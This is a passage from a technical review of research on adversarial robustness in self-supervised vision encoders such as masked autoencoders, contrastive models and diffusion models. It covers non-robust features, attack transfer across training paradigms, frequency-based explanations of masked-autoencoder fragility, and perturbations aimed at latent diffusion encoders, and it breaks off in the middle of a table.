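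Even if an MAE modelled a small adversarial perturbation perfectly, its squared error would fall very little, so a self-supervised encoder has little incentive to represent the perturbation. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and if they typically vary by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, their squared variation adds up to about 192. A perturbation of length 0.5 adds only 0.25, roughly a thousandth of that total.

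Contrastive training may remove the pattern altogether, since it crops and recolours every image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* provides some related evidence. It tested networks trained only on non-robust features of medical images. After ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, their accuracy was barely above chance on four of the five datasets.

These results suggest that an MAE makes little use of the faint patterns that separate ten classes for a supervised network. But an MAE could rely on other faint patterns, and there is no reason to expect a supervised filter to pick those out.

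### Making a model reconstruct a different picture

In an appendix, Li and colleagues therefore built non-robust datasets from the self-supervised models themselves. Let u be the input that the attacker adjusts, x an unrelated target picture, Γ the random masking or added noise, and f the whole model, including any decoder. For an MAE, they solved

min over u of ‖ f(Γ(u)) − x ‖²

and for a diffusion model,

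min over u of ‖ f(Γ(u)) − (x − u) ‖²

Li and colleagues followed the settings of the earlier non-robust datasets, keeping u within an l2 distance of 0.5 from its starting point. The MAE formula expresses the hypothesis of this topic as an optimization problem. Solving it means searching for an invisible change to a picture of a truck, for example, that makes the model fill in a frog. If such a change exists, something in it must lead the model to the frog, and Li and colleagues assume that this is a non-robust feature. They gave u the label of x, trained new encoders of all four kinds on the resulting images and probed them on ordinary pictures.

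The diffusion formula is harder to interpret. The denoiser's output is a guess at the noise, which has to be subtracted to get the picture. If the guess is x − u, subtracting it moves the picture away from x. With a_t and e as in Ho and colleagues' noising formula, the guess that would restore x is

e + √( a_t / (1 − a_t) ) · (u − x)

The printed formula has the opposite sign and leaves out the noise and the scale factor. Unless the code differed from the formula, these perturbations depend on x but don't make the model reconstruct it.

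They ran the experiment twice on CIFAR-10, once starting u from random noise and once from a random picture. The table gives the new encoders' accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 10%.

| Start | Model attacked | Supervised | Contrastive | MAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Contrastive | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Noise | MAE | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
| Noise | Diffusion | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |
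| Picture | Contrastive | 22.18 | 41.80 | 14.33 | 11.91 |
| Picture | MAE | 14.11 | 9.29 | 32.80 | 21.78 |
| Picture | Diffusion | 12.47 | 9.86 | 18.25 | 39.41 |

Li and colleagues interpret both halves of the table as showing that each model's non-robust features are much more useful to its own paradigm than to the others. With a noise start, this is clearly true of the contrastive data, where the matching encoder leads the next best by 41 points, and of the diffusion data, where it leads by 13. It is hardly true of the MAE data, where a new MAE reached 22.19% and a contrastive encoder 21.65%. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so we can't tell whether that half-point difference is meaningful. With a picture start, however, the MAE leads by 11 points on the MAE data.

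The noise start may simply be a bad test for an MAE. Each pixel of random noise is independent of its neighbours, so the visible patches give no information about the hidden ones except through the perturbation, and an MAE has almost nothing to learn from such pictures. The noise start could help contrastive training, because two crops of the same noise picture also have little in common apart from the perturbation, so the encoder has to use the perturbation to match them. Real pictures contain easier clues for matching crops, which would explain why the contrastive result fell from 60.02% to 41.80% with a picture start while the MAE and diffusion results rose.

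Another regularity in the table fits the "one paradigm" reading less well. In five of the six rows, the second-best data come from the encoder whose training is most like the attacked model's. Contrastive data work second best for supervised encoders, and diffusion data for MAEs. MAE data work second best for diffusion encoders when the start is a picture. The shared architecture of the supervised and contrastive encoders could explain part of this, but the MAE was a transformer and the denoiser a convolutional network. Perhaps models that reconstruct pictures share some faint patterns that classifiers don't use. The gaps in some rows are only a few points, so this needs more runs before anyone relies on it.

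### How well the test fits the hypothesis

In the relearning test on supervised networks, the labels made the new network learn from the perturbation. But the new MAE in this experiment trained on u in the usual way, by restoring u's own hidden patches, and never had to produce x. Only the label given to the probe linked the perturbed truck to the frog.

A perturbation could carry a lot of information about x that any MAE would use to reconstruct x, and the new encoder might still ignore the perturbation during training because it contributes so little to the pixels of u. A proper test would train the new MAE to predict the hidden patches of x from the visible patches of u, then measure its reconstruction error on ordinary images.

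Probe accuracy is a poor substitute for that error. A perturbation that indicated a hidden patch was dark green instead of light blue would greatly help reconstruction but might not help distinguish a frog from a deer. He and colleagues also found that a linear probe understates what an MAE's features contain. Low accuracy on the MAE data is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

High accuracy would not settle the question either, because robust features can leak into the data. The easiest way to make an MAE reconstruct a frog may be to blend a trace of the frog into the truck. Two images whose values typically differ by about a third of the brightness range are about 18 apart in l2 distance, so a perturbation budget of 0.5 covers just under 3% of that distance. Nobody would notice a frog blended in at 3%, but its colours and broad shapes are robust features that a network could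 learn from thousands of examples.

Goh's linear classifier, which used only robust features, reached 23.5% on the supervised random-target set, slightly above the two best results from the MAE data with a noise start. The comparison is loose because the two sets of perturbations came from different kinds of attack. Always choosing the target from the class after the starting picture's would remove most of the doubt, as it did for supervised networks, but Li and colleagues drew the starting pictures at random.

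The perturbation budget may be too tight for an MAE. If the model hides three quarters of the patches, an evenly spread perturbation of length 0.5 has a length of only 0.25 on the visible patches. The attacker also has to find one perturbation that works for many masks. The paper gives no figure for how close the reconstructions came to their targets, so the attack may have moved them only a small part of the way from truck to frog.

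The diffusion model can use the pattern only if it is still detectable after noise is added. A perturbation of length 0.5 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale has length 1 on the −1 to 1 scale that these models use. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, it changes each value by about 0.018. At step 90, the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.29, about 16 times as large. A network that knew the pattern could still detect it by combining the evidence from all the values, which would make it stand out by 3.3 standard deviations. This falls to about 1 by step 260 and 0.3 by step 500.

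A denoiser can therefore use such patterns when the noise is light but not when it is heavy. Li and colleagues made their perturbations and read the denoiser's features at the same fixed timestep, so their 39.41% is evidence about that timestep alone. A perturbation made there might have no effect at the noise levels where the model has to supply a picture's composition.

The models and images were also small. The CIFAR-10 encoders were a ResNet-18, a "tiny" vision transformer and a small denoiser, and Li and colleagues used common default settings without tuning them because they were studying the features rather than trying to maximize accuracy. That is reasonable when the gaps are as large as those in the contrastive rows, but less reassuring for the MAE, whose low scores could come partly from a weak encoder. The appendix reports raw accuracies for these tests and doesn't divide them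 by each encoder's accuracy on ordinary images.

Despite these reservations, the results from runs that started from a picture count against the idea that attacks on reconstruction exploit only adversarial bugs. A new MAE learned something from perturbations made on another MAE that helped it classify ordinary pictures at more than three times chance accuracy. A quirk found only in the attacked model would not have helped the new one. The shared signal might be a non-robust pattern or a faint copy of the target, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

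### A contradiction or a narrower claim

Li and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Ilyas and colleagues, who define a feature as useful if it correlates with the label. This definition does not imply that a model trained without labels will learn the feature. Suppose that the X-ray machine in one hospital leaves a faint stripe on every image. A classifier trained to identify the hospital would use the stripe because it predicts the label so well. An MAE trained on the same images might drop the stripe from its representation because it accounts for so little of the pixel error. The stripe would then have a low cross-paradigm score, even though it would still predict the hospital just as well.

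The comparison with backdoors is also imperfect, because an attacker creates the link between the stamp and the label, and that link exists only in pictures the attacker has altered. Non-robust features predict the labels of clean test pictures, as Li and colleagues' own supervised results confirm, so they are patterns in the data, however little they resemble what people look for.

Later work supports the claim for supervised learning. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the random-target experiment on five medical image datasets with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A network that learned only from the perturbations reached 59.24% balanced accuracy (which weights classes equally) on nine tissue classes, where guessing gives 11%. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, the figure was 81.62%. As before, random targets can let robust features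 leak in, so these figures may be somewhat too high. The experiment includes no self-supervised encoder.

Li and colleagues do rule out a broader reading of the theory, in which non-robust features are general-purpose properties of images that any good encoder would learn. The patterns that make a supervised classifier vulnerable do not seem to be the ones that an MAE or a diffusion model relies on. If these models are vulnerable because of features, those features are largely specific to them. The theory's explanation of why adversarial examples transfer would then apply mainly to models with similar objectives.

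### Attacks that cross from one paradigm to another

Li and colleagues tested this prediction by attacking each encoder through a linear head and trying the perturbed images on the others. Perturbations made on one supervised network usually fooled the other two, although the three had different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3). The perturbations did much less damage to encoders trained under a different paradigm, and transfer was poor even between supervised and contrastive encoders with the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that the paradigm matters far more than the architecture.

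That comparison is useful but covers only one pair. All the supervised networks were convolutional, so the poor transfer to and from the MAE might have occurred because the MAE is a transformer. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, cite Li and colleagues' result as a challenge to the feature theory. They didn't repeat the experiment, but they measured how much accuracy various ImageNet encoders lose under a range of attacks. MoCo v3 lost 46% of its accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 61% with a vision transformer of similar size. DINO lost more with a ResNet-50 (55%) than with a larger transformer (42%).

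Among the seven self-supervised ResNet-50s, the loss ranged from 46% to 57%, and a supervised ResNet-50 lost 55%. The effect of architecture was as large as that of the objective. These figures measure robustness, not transfer, but they make it hard to attribute a difference to the paradigm when the architecture also changes.

Stronger attacks transfer quite easily between paradigms. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator network to disturb the internal features of an MAE, without labels or a supervised model. The generator was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and could change each pixel by up to 10/255. The paper then tested this generator's perturbations, and those of a generator trained against DINO, on supervised classifiers. The table gives the share of 1,000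 images on which each classifier was fooled.

| Classifier | Generator trained on MAE | Generator trained on DINO | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 94.36% | 86.54% | 96.78% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 78.07% | 57.59% | 81.70% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 47.38% | 33.05% | 59.83% |
| MaxViT (transformer) | 31.85% | 21.27% | 41.29% |

The ResNet-50 differs from the MAE in architecture and objective, yet the perturbations fooled it on most pictures. Two earlier generator attacks trained on a supervised vision transformer fooled the ResNet-50 on 74.32% and 21.83% of pictures, so the MAE's different objective did not greatly hinder the attack. The MAE perturbations also harmed the convolutional networks in the table more than the transformers, even though the MAE is a transformer.

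Wu and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the local textures that masked image modeling captures, which complement the larger shapes that DINO captures. This is compatible with MAEs and classifiers sharing non-robust features, but doesn't establish that they do. A pattern that obscures fine texture could disrupt any network that uses texture, without containing evidence for a particular class. The attack had no target class, so any wrong answer counted as a success. A targeted attack, or a new classifier trained on the perturbed images, would be more informative.

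The perturbation budget probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Li and colleagues, who allowed 4/255. In supervised networks, Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial bugs were common at small budgets and rare at larger ones. The search method also matters, because Wu and colleagues designed their generator for transfer and trained it on a huge set of images, whereas an ordinary attack fits its perturbation to one image and one model. Poor transfer under an ordinary attack at 4/255 shows that the easiest perturbations differ between paradigms, but slightly larger perturbations may still reveal shared weaknesses.

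### Robust pictures and fragile encoders

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should reduce it. Li and colleagues used two adversarially trained networks, one supervised and one contrastive, to build robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained all four kinds of encoder on each version with standard training. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 4/255.

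| Training pictures | Contrastive | MAE | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 2.33 | 3.41 | 0.00 |
| Robust, from the supervised network | 0.23 | 2.73 | 2.54 | 3.52 |
| Robust, from the contrastive network | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 2.21 |

The robust pictures gave the MAE and the diffusion encoder no real protection. One version raised the MAE's accuracy by 0.4 points, about the spread between runs, and the other lowered it. The diffusion encoder did worse with both. The two models' small lead on ordinary pictures may also mean little, because Li and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses. The published code for that version could overstate the accuracy of randomized models.

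Li and colleagues measured higher robustness for supervised classifiers in a later version of their paper. In an early version, they reported 3.65% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5, compared with 15.71% under PGD, and suggested that the robustness Ilyas and colleagues had reported might be an artefact of a weak attack. The later version adds a test of data augmentation, in which accuracy under l2 AutoAttack was 8.24% with no augmentation, 19.49% with random flips and crops, and 20.76% with colour changes as well. The last two figures are close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD, so the partial robustness they found seems to be real. The later abstract therefore limits the claim of non-robustness to self-supervised encoders.

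Augmentation made no such difference to the self-supervised encoders. Li and colleagues used it while training the probes and still found negligible robustness.

One explanation is that the filters removed the wrong patterns. A robust classifier is trained to ignore faint patterns that would make it misclassify an image, but not those that would make an MAE reconstruct hidden patches wrongly, so the second kind may have remained in the pictures. Training an ordinary MAE on a robust dataset built from an adversarially trained MAE would test this.

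The contrastive results give some reason to think that would help little. The contrastive encoder had a filter made with its own kind of objective, but its accuracy under attack rose only from 0.22% to 1.28%. Some of its fragility must come from ordinary training, regardless of what the pictures contain, and the same could be true of encoders trained to predict pixels.

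## Why predicting pixels can make masked autoencoders fragile

Among encoders that learn by filling in hidden patches, MAEs seem unusually easy to fool. Huang and colleagues argue that this is because predicting raw pixels rewards a model for capturing fine detail, which lies in the medium and high frequencies of an image. Adversarial perturbations mostly lie in these frequencies too, so they should harm an MAE more than a model trained to predict something coarser.

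### Frequency in an image

The frequency of a pattern is how quickly its brightness changes from one place to the next. A row of four pixels with values 110, 90, 110 and 90 is the sum of a constant 100 and a pattern that alternates between +10 and −10. The constant has the lowest possible frequency, and the alternating pattern has the highest that a grid of pixels can hold.

Any picture splits in this way into wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole frame to ones that repeat every two pixels. The Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) are standard ways to compute the strength of each pattern. The shading of a sky is mostly low-frequency, while fur, grass and camera noise contain a lot of high frequencies. Blurring removes high frequencies. For example, averaging each pixel in the row above with its neighbour makes every value 100, which removes the alternation.

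### Pixels against tokens

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the prediction target by comparing MAE with BEiT and PeCo, which also hide patches but predict tokens instead of pixels. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of patch types, and a separate, pretrained network assigns one to each patch. Two patches of lawn can share a token even if their blades of grass differ, so the model doesn't have to predict individual blades. PeCo's vocabulary is meant to follow image content more closely than BEiT's.

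All the models were base-size vision transformers with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16). The three masked models were pretrained with the same recipe for 800 epochs. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the masked models on ImageNet for 100 epochs and compared them with a supervised model and MoCo v3. The PGD attack ran for 20 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
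|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

MAE had the second-best clean accuracy but the worst accuracy under attack, apart from a tie with BEiT at zero. It also came last under three other attacks. Under one of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, MAE's accuracy was 5.9%, while the other models scored between 18.6% and 25.2%.

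The results for the token models depend more on the attack. PeCo beats the supervised model by five points under PGD at 0.5/255 but falls below it under AutoAttack. The table is therefore good evidence that this MAE was the weakest of the five, but poor evidence that predicting tokens makes a model as robust as supervised training does.

MAE is weaker than the others under l2 attacks as well as l-infinity ones. AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.2 left it with 5.9% accuracy, compared with 13.7% to 20.9% for the others. The l2 results for PGD, which show almost no difference between MAE and the supervised model, are harder to trust. PGD left MAE with 58.4% accuracy at a budget of about 0.39, nearly twice AutoAttack's if both use the same pixel scale, so the PGD attack was evidently weak.

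These budgets are tiny. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so it can't store a perturbation of half a level. At one whole level, AutoAttack defeats all five models almost completely. MAE's extra fragility is therefore more useful as a clue to what causes adversarial vulnerability than as a reason to choose BEiT for a system that must resist attacks.

### The evidence for a frequency effect

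Huang and colleagues first removed the medium and high frequencies from clean test images. They applied a Fourier transform to each image, kept only the frequencies within a chosen distance of the lowest one, and converted the result back to an image. MAE lost more accuracy than the supervised model and the other masked models, so the fine-tuned MAE evidently depended more on the missing frequencies.

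To measure sensitivity directly, they then converted images with a DCT and computed the gradient of the classification loss for each frequency instead of each pixel. A large gradient means a small change at that frequency has a large effect on the loss. In the resulting maps, MAE depended relatively more on medium and high frequencies than the other models did. The pattern within each map matters more than its overall brightness, because a network that is more sensitive to everything has larger gradients at every frequency.

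The experiment that comes closest to changing only the target adds a second term to MAE's pretraining loss:

L = L_pixel + Σ_(l = 3, 6, 9, 12) ‖ f_l(x) − f_l(x̂) ‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstructed image and f_l gives the activations of a small pretrained vision transformer at block l. The new term, a perceptual loss, penalizes reconstructions whose activations differ from those of the original image, even if their pixels are close. Accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD at 1/255 and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, the latter higher than any model in the table. Clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%.

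This is good evidence that the target affects robustness, but weaker evidence that pixels are the problem, because the new loss still includes the pixel term. The MAE may have become more robust because it learned something useful from the small transformer rather than because it relied less on fine detail. The gain was also smaller on other datasets. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose only from 17.8% to 19.0%.

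Huang and colleagues also tried a remedy that adds learned patterns to the medium and high frequencies of test images. This fits their account but doesn't show why the MAE became fragile.

### Does a pixel loss reward fine detail?

The first link in the chain is less obvious than it sounds. If the transform is suitably scaled, the squared error between two images equals the sum of the squared errors at each frequency:

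‖ x̂ − x ‖² = Σ_k | X̂_k − X_k |²

where X_k is the strength of frequency k. Each frequency therefore counts in proportion to how wrong the model gets it. In the four-pixel row, a guess of 100 everywhere misses the alternation completely and has a squared error of 400. A guess of 90, 70, 90, 70 reproduces the alternation perfectly but is too dark, and its error is 1,600. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, so a plain pixel loss mainly rewards getting the broad shading right.

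The target that Huang and colleagues describe, however, is normalized pixels. Usually, the training program subtracts each patch's average value from its pixels and divides the result by the patch's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the lowest frequency from the target. The division makes a patch of sky whose values vary by one brightness level count as much as a patch of fur whose values vary by forty. Both steps give fine detail more weight. Training two MAEs that differ only in this normalization would test the first link.

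An MAE can also use fine detail that it never has to reproduce. For example, the texture of grass in a visible patch indicates that the hidden patch beside it is green. But a model that predicts tokens, such as BEiT, can use the same clue, because whether a patch shows grass also affects its token, so this use of detail can't explain why MAE is more fragile.

### Other differences between the models

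BEiT and PeCo differ from MAE in more than their targets. Their tokens come from separately trained networks, so both models learn indirectly from what those networks learned. During pretraining, MAE's encoder processes only the visible patches, whereas BEiT's also processes placeholders for the hidden ones. Any of these differences could affect robustness.

The comparison by Çağatan and colleagues shows how much such details can matter. They tested three versions of MoCo, all with a ResNet-50 architecture and a contrastive objective. Averaged over all their attacks, the first version lost 71% of its accuracy, the second 52% and the third 46%. They credit the second version's improvement mostly to a better projector, and the third's to an extra prediction network and larger batches. Since such changes can make this much difference within one family, the gap between MAE and BEiT does not necessarily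 come from predicting pixels rather than tokens.

Data augmentation seems to matter less. Huang and colleagues suggest that MoCo v3 did slightly better because contrastive training alters its images so strongly. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, though, a related method, BYOL, lost 56% of its accuracy to attacks made separately for each image when pretrained with colour changes, and 60% when pretrained without them. Longer training also made little difference. SwAV, another self-supervised method, lost 66% after 100 epochs and 63% after 800.

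Their study is the broadest recent comparison of self-supervised encoders, but its averages need careful interpretation. They cover 34 attacks of very different strength, so an encoder can rank well by resisting the weaker ones. At a budget of 1 (apparently one level out of 255), PGD left every ResNet-50 with at most 1.5% accuracy, while an attack that changes a single pixel left them all with at least 66%.

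The ranking also depends on the task. With frozen encoders, attacks cut the segmentation score by 73% to 78% and the score for detecting people by 75% to 85%. MoCo v3, the most robust on ImageNet, ranked in the middle at detecting people, and VICReg, a self-supervised method that also did well on ImageNet, ranked second from last. Çağatan and colleagues also tested a base-size MAE but report only that its robustness was neither consistently high nor consistently low, whereas MAE ranked last in Huang and colleagues' tests.

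### What fine-tuning may have changed

Supervised fine-tuning could have created some of the differences that Huang and colleagues measured. Their fine-tuned MoCo v3 kept 11.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255. Çağatan and colleagues attacked a MoCo v3 transformer of the same size through a linear probe, with the same number of steps and the same budget, and it kept 1.14%. The two teams may have used different step sizes or copies of the model, but the gap between their results is about as large as the biggest gap between MAE and any other model in Huang and colleagues' PGD results at that budget.

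Çağatan and colleagues also checked whether encoders that were vulnerable on ImageNet were vulnerable on other datasets. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the encoders rank in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For attacks made separately for each image, the correlation was 0.79 with linear probes but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it was 0.83 with linear probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning. These figures are rough because they come from only eight models, but 0.12 is far below the other three.

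Fine-tuning thus seems to change the vulnerability that Huang and colleagues measured, but mostly preserve the vulnerability to universal perturbations that comes from pretraining. Comparing MAE and BEiT under universal perturbations would therefore be a better test of how their pretraining targets affect vulnerability.

Huang and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuning contributes to MAE's fragility. They compared the activations for clean and perturbed images at each of the 12 layers. The perturbation shifted activations by similar amounts in all three masked models until the last three layers, where it shifted MAE's much more. They suggest that fine-tuning changed these layers most, because features learned for predicting pixels are far from what a classifier needs. They add that MAE's pretrained layers are often fine-tuned at higher learning rates than BEiT's.

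If pixel prediction had simply made the encoder too sensitive to fine detail, we might expect the early layers, which process the pixels first, to differ as well. The frequency explanation is still possible, since MAE could carry fine detail into later layers before using it. But the evidence fits at least as well with a weakness that arises when fine-tuning turns pixel features into class features. Repeating the attacks with frozen encoders would help separate the two explanations.

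### From high frequencies to non-robust features

Even if MAE does depend more on high frequencies, it need not depend on non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues require to be both predictive and brittle. MAE does worse when the medium and high frequencies are filtered out, so something in them is predictive. The attacks show that something is brittle, but neither experiment shows that it is the same thing. An MAE might recognize dogs by their fur texture, which a tiny perturbation can't change much, and also magnify some other high-frequency pattern that carries no information.

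The low-pass test also measures usefulness for classification after fine-tuning, not for reconstruction. A texture that helps identify a dog's breed may not help predict hidden pixels, and vice versa.

The last step in the argument, that perturbations lie in the medium and high frequencies, doesn't explain why the network is sensitive to those frequencies. PGD follows the network's gradient, so if a network is sensitive to fine detail, its perturbations will contain fine detail, whatever the reason for the sensitivity. A more informative attack would restrict the perturbation to low frequencies and then to high ones. If Huang and colleagues are right, MAE should be about as robust as BEiT against the low-frequency attack and much weaker against the high-frequency one. Relearning would still be needed to test whether the high-frequency perturbations contain predictive patterns.

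### Why another test ranked MAE higher

Li and colleagues found a different ranking on CIFAR-10, where their MAE kept about two points more accuracy under AutoAttack than the contrastive and supervised encoders. They concluded that encoders trained by reconstruction are slightly more robust.

Masks could account for this difference. If an encoder still hides three quarters of the patches at test time, three quarters of the perturbation has no effect, and the attacker can't know which part will matter. Li and colleagues tested their MAE with the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random outputs, which would be appropriate if masking was on. Huang and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier fine-tuned from an MAE, so they did not have to deal with that randomness.

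Image size also affects robustness. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR picture, so changing every value by the same amount gives a perturbation seven times as large in L2 norm. Small changes can add up over many more inputs, which would explain why perturbation budgets that barely affect a CIFAR network can defeat an ImageNet one. The meaning of "high frequency" also changes with image size. A pattern that repeats every four pixels may be the legs of a horse in a picture 32 pixels wide, but is more likely to be the texture of its coat in one 224 pixels wide. A frequency effect found on ImageNet might therefore not appear on CIFAR-10.

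Li and colleagues also used linear probes on frozen encoders, and they compared a small transformer MAE with convolutional encoders. All the accuracies were so close to zero that a two-point lead could come from any of these choices. The lead doesn't refute the result from Huang and colleagues, who used larger models closer to those in use, but that result was for a fine-tuned MAE and doesn't show that a frozen one is weaker than its rivals. Pulfer and colleagues' attacks showed that frozen MAEs are not robust in absolute terms.

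### Robust to blur, fragile under attack

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, found that a fine-tuned MAE copes well with blurred and partly covered images, even though blurring should badly hurt a model that depends on fine detail. They tested a base-size model on 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. It classified 89.8% of the images correctly under the weakest of ten levels of blur and 80.8% under the strongest.

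They also covered the patches that contributed most to the model's answer, as estimated from its attention weights. Accuracy stayed high with half the patches covered and was still 60.8% with 90% covered. Training may explain some of this, because an MAE sees only a quarter of each image during pretraining. When Shrivastava and colleagues randomly masked the same image 100 times, the representations all pointed in nearly the same direction.

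The strongest blur changed pixel values by about 25 brightness levels (root mean square). Huang and colleagues' PGD perturbations changed no value by more than half a level, yet they reduced a model of the same type to 14.3% accuracy. The two studies used different test images, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

A classifier can do well without fine detail and still be easy to mislead by changing that detail. Blur removes evidence, while an adversarial perturbation replaces it with evidence for the wrong answer. In the earlier example with 1,000 weak coordinates, suppose that 500 represent fine detail. Setting those 500 to zero leaves the classifier right 98.7% of the time, because the other 500 are enough. Shifting the same 500 by 0.3 each against the label leaves it right only 6% of the time.

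The blur results are therefore compatible with the frequency account, but they limit it. Most of the information the MAE needed to recognize those ten classes survived the loss of fine detail, so it can't have relied on high frequencies alone. Shrivastava and colleagues tested no other model under blur, so their results don't conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that MAE loses more than the models it was compared with when high frequencies are removed. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a standard set of image corruptions, and added noise hurt the MAE's performance more than blur did. We would expect this if false fine detail does more harm than missing fine detail, although the amounts of noise and blur are hard to compare.

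Spreading evidence evenly across an image could help a model cope with covered patches but also make it more vulnerable to attack, because an attacker can weaken the evidence in more places. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from all 196 patches of an image, and each contributes 1 in favour of the right class. Covering half of them leaves a total of 98, which still clearly favours the right class. But an attacker who can lower each patch's contribution by 1.1 brings the total to −19.6.

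Huang and colleagues found some signs that MAE spreads its evidence evenly across the image. Adversarial perturbations against MAE were more uniform than those against the other models and had the lowest variance, at 1.54 compared with 1.66 to 1.84 (in units of 0.0001). In MAE's middle layers, the vectors for individual patches were also unusually similar to the class token. But BEiT showed the same similarity, and PeCo's perturbations were almost as uniform as MAE's, although both models were more robust. Spreading out the evidence may contribute to MAE's fragility, but it doesn't explain the robustness gap between MAE and the token models.

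Shrivastava and colleagues also compared the average patch vector of each clean image with that of its degraded copy. The cosine similarity fell from 0.966 under the weakest blur to 0.790 under the strongest. At the strongest level, it averaged about 0.915 for images the model still classified correctly and 0.289 for those it got wrong. Errors in this test were associated with large changes in the representation, but a well-designed attack can cause an error with a much smaller change.

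### What happens to reconstruction and attention

Tests of a classifier leave open whether an attack also disrupts the task that the MAE was trained on. Dou and colleagues measured both the reconstruction error and the change in attention on 150 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with half of each image's patches hidden. Their measure of the change in attention is

AMV = average over images of ‖ A_adv − A ‖

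where A and A_adv are the decoder's attention weights for the clean and perturbed image. It rose sharply even at a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, and later levelled off, since attention weights can only change so much. The reconstruction error followed the same trend. MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also hides patches, behaved similarly.

One example shows a cassette tape with a hidden patch over one of its holes. The decoder reconstructs that patch mostly from the surrounding patches and the tape's other hole when the image is clean, but gives a lot of weight to distant patches with different colours and shapes when the image is perturbed.

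Dou and colleagues made the perturbations with AutoAttack, which uses class scores to make a classifier fail, so the damage to reconstruction was a side effect. This is some evidence that classifiers and MAEs are sensitive to the same small changes, as they would be if they shared non-robust features. But the damage would also occur if the MAE were sensitive to small changes of almost any kind.

They argue that distorted attention is what ruins the reconstruction, and they support this with a lower bound:

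L_adv ≥ ½ · L_clean + ½ · average( h · ‖ A_adv − A ‖² − c )

L_clean and L_adv are the reconstruction errors for clean and perturbed images, h is a positive constant, and c accounts for the bias of the reconstruction. The bound guarantees a higher error only if h · ‖A_adv − A‖², averaged over images and decoder layers, is greater than L_clean + c. If attention changes less than this, the error may not increase.

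The matching trend also doesn't show that attention is the cause. In each attention layer, a patch's new vector is a weighted sum of the other patches' vectors. A perturbation changes both the weights and the vectors, so the error could rise with the change in attention even if most of the damage came through the vectors. One could test this by running the perturbed image through the decoder with the attention weights from the clean image. If the reconstruction recovers, the changed weights caused most of the damage.

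Another useful comparison would be random noise of the same size as AutoAttack's perturbations. If the noise damaged the reconstruction as much, the MAE would simply be magnifying small changes, and non-robust features would not be needed to explain the result. If it did much less damage, the direction of the perturbation would matter, as both the feature theory and the superposition account predict.

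## Why the compressing encoder of a latent diffusion model is easy to attack

A latent diffusion model uses separate networks to compress, denoise and decode, so researchers can run each one alone and find out where a perturbation does its damage. Editing a picture with such a model involves all of them:

picture → encoder → latent → added noise → denoiser → edited latent → decoder → edited picture

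The amount of added noise sets the strength of the edit, and a text prompt guides what the denoiser fills in.

Most of the experiments come from attempts to protect pictures, so the attacker is the picture's owner. An artist perturbs a painting before posting it, hoping that a diffusion model used to edit it will produce a ruined picture, or that a model fine-tuned on it won't learn its style.

### The damage is already in the latent

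Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, tested three such attacks on 600 portraits, landscapes, artworks and anime pictures, using 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. PhotoGuard pulls the latent towards that of another picture, AdvDM increases the denoiser's error in predicting the noise, and Mist does both. After normalizing the latent and pixel spaces, Xue and colleagues found that the largest change in any latent value was up to about 10 times the largest change in any pixel value.

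The AdvDM result is the most informative because AdvDM's objective depends only on the predicted noise. PhotoGuard and Mist are designed to cause a large change in the latent, so such a change is expected from them.

Xue and colleagues then encoded and decoded the perturbed pictures without the denoiser. The decoded pictures already had the flaws that appeared in the edited ones, such as garish colours after AdvDM or traces of the target picture after PhotoGuard.

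Guo and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet pictures at the same budget. The table compares the decoded pictures with the clean originals. The third column converts the peak signal-to-noise ratio into a root-mean-square error in brightness levels out of 255.

| Picture encoded and decoded | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pixel error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.11 dB | 8.9 | 0.868 |
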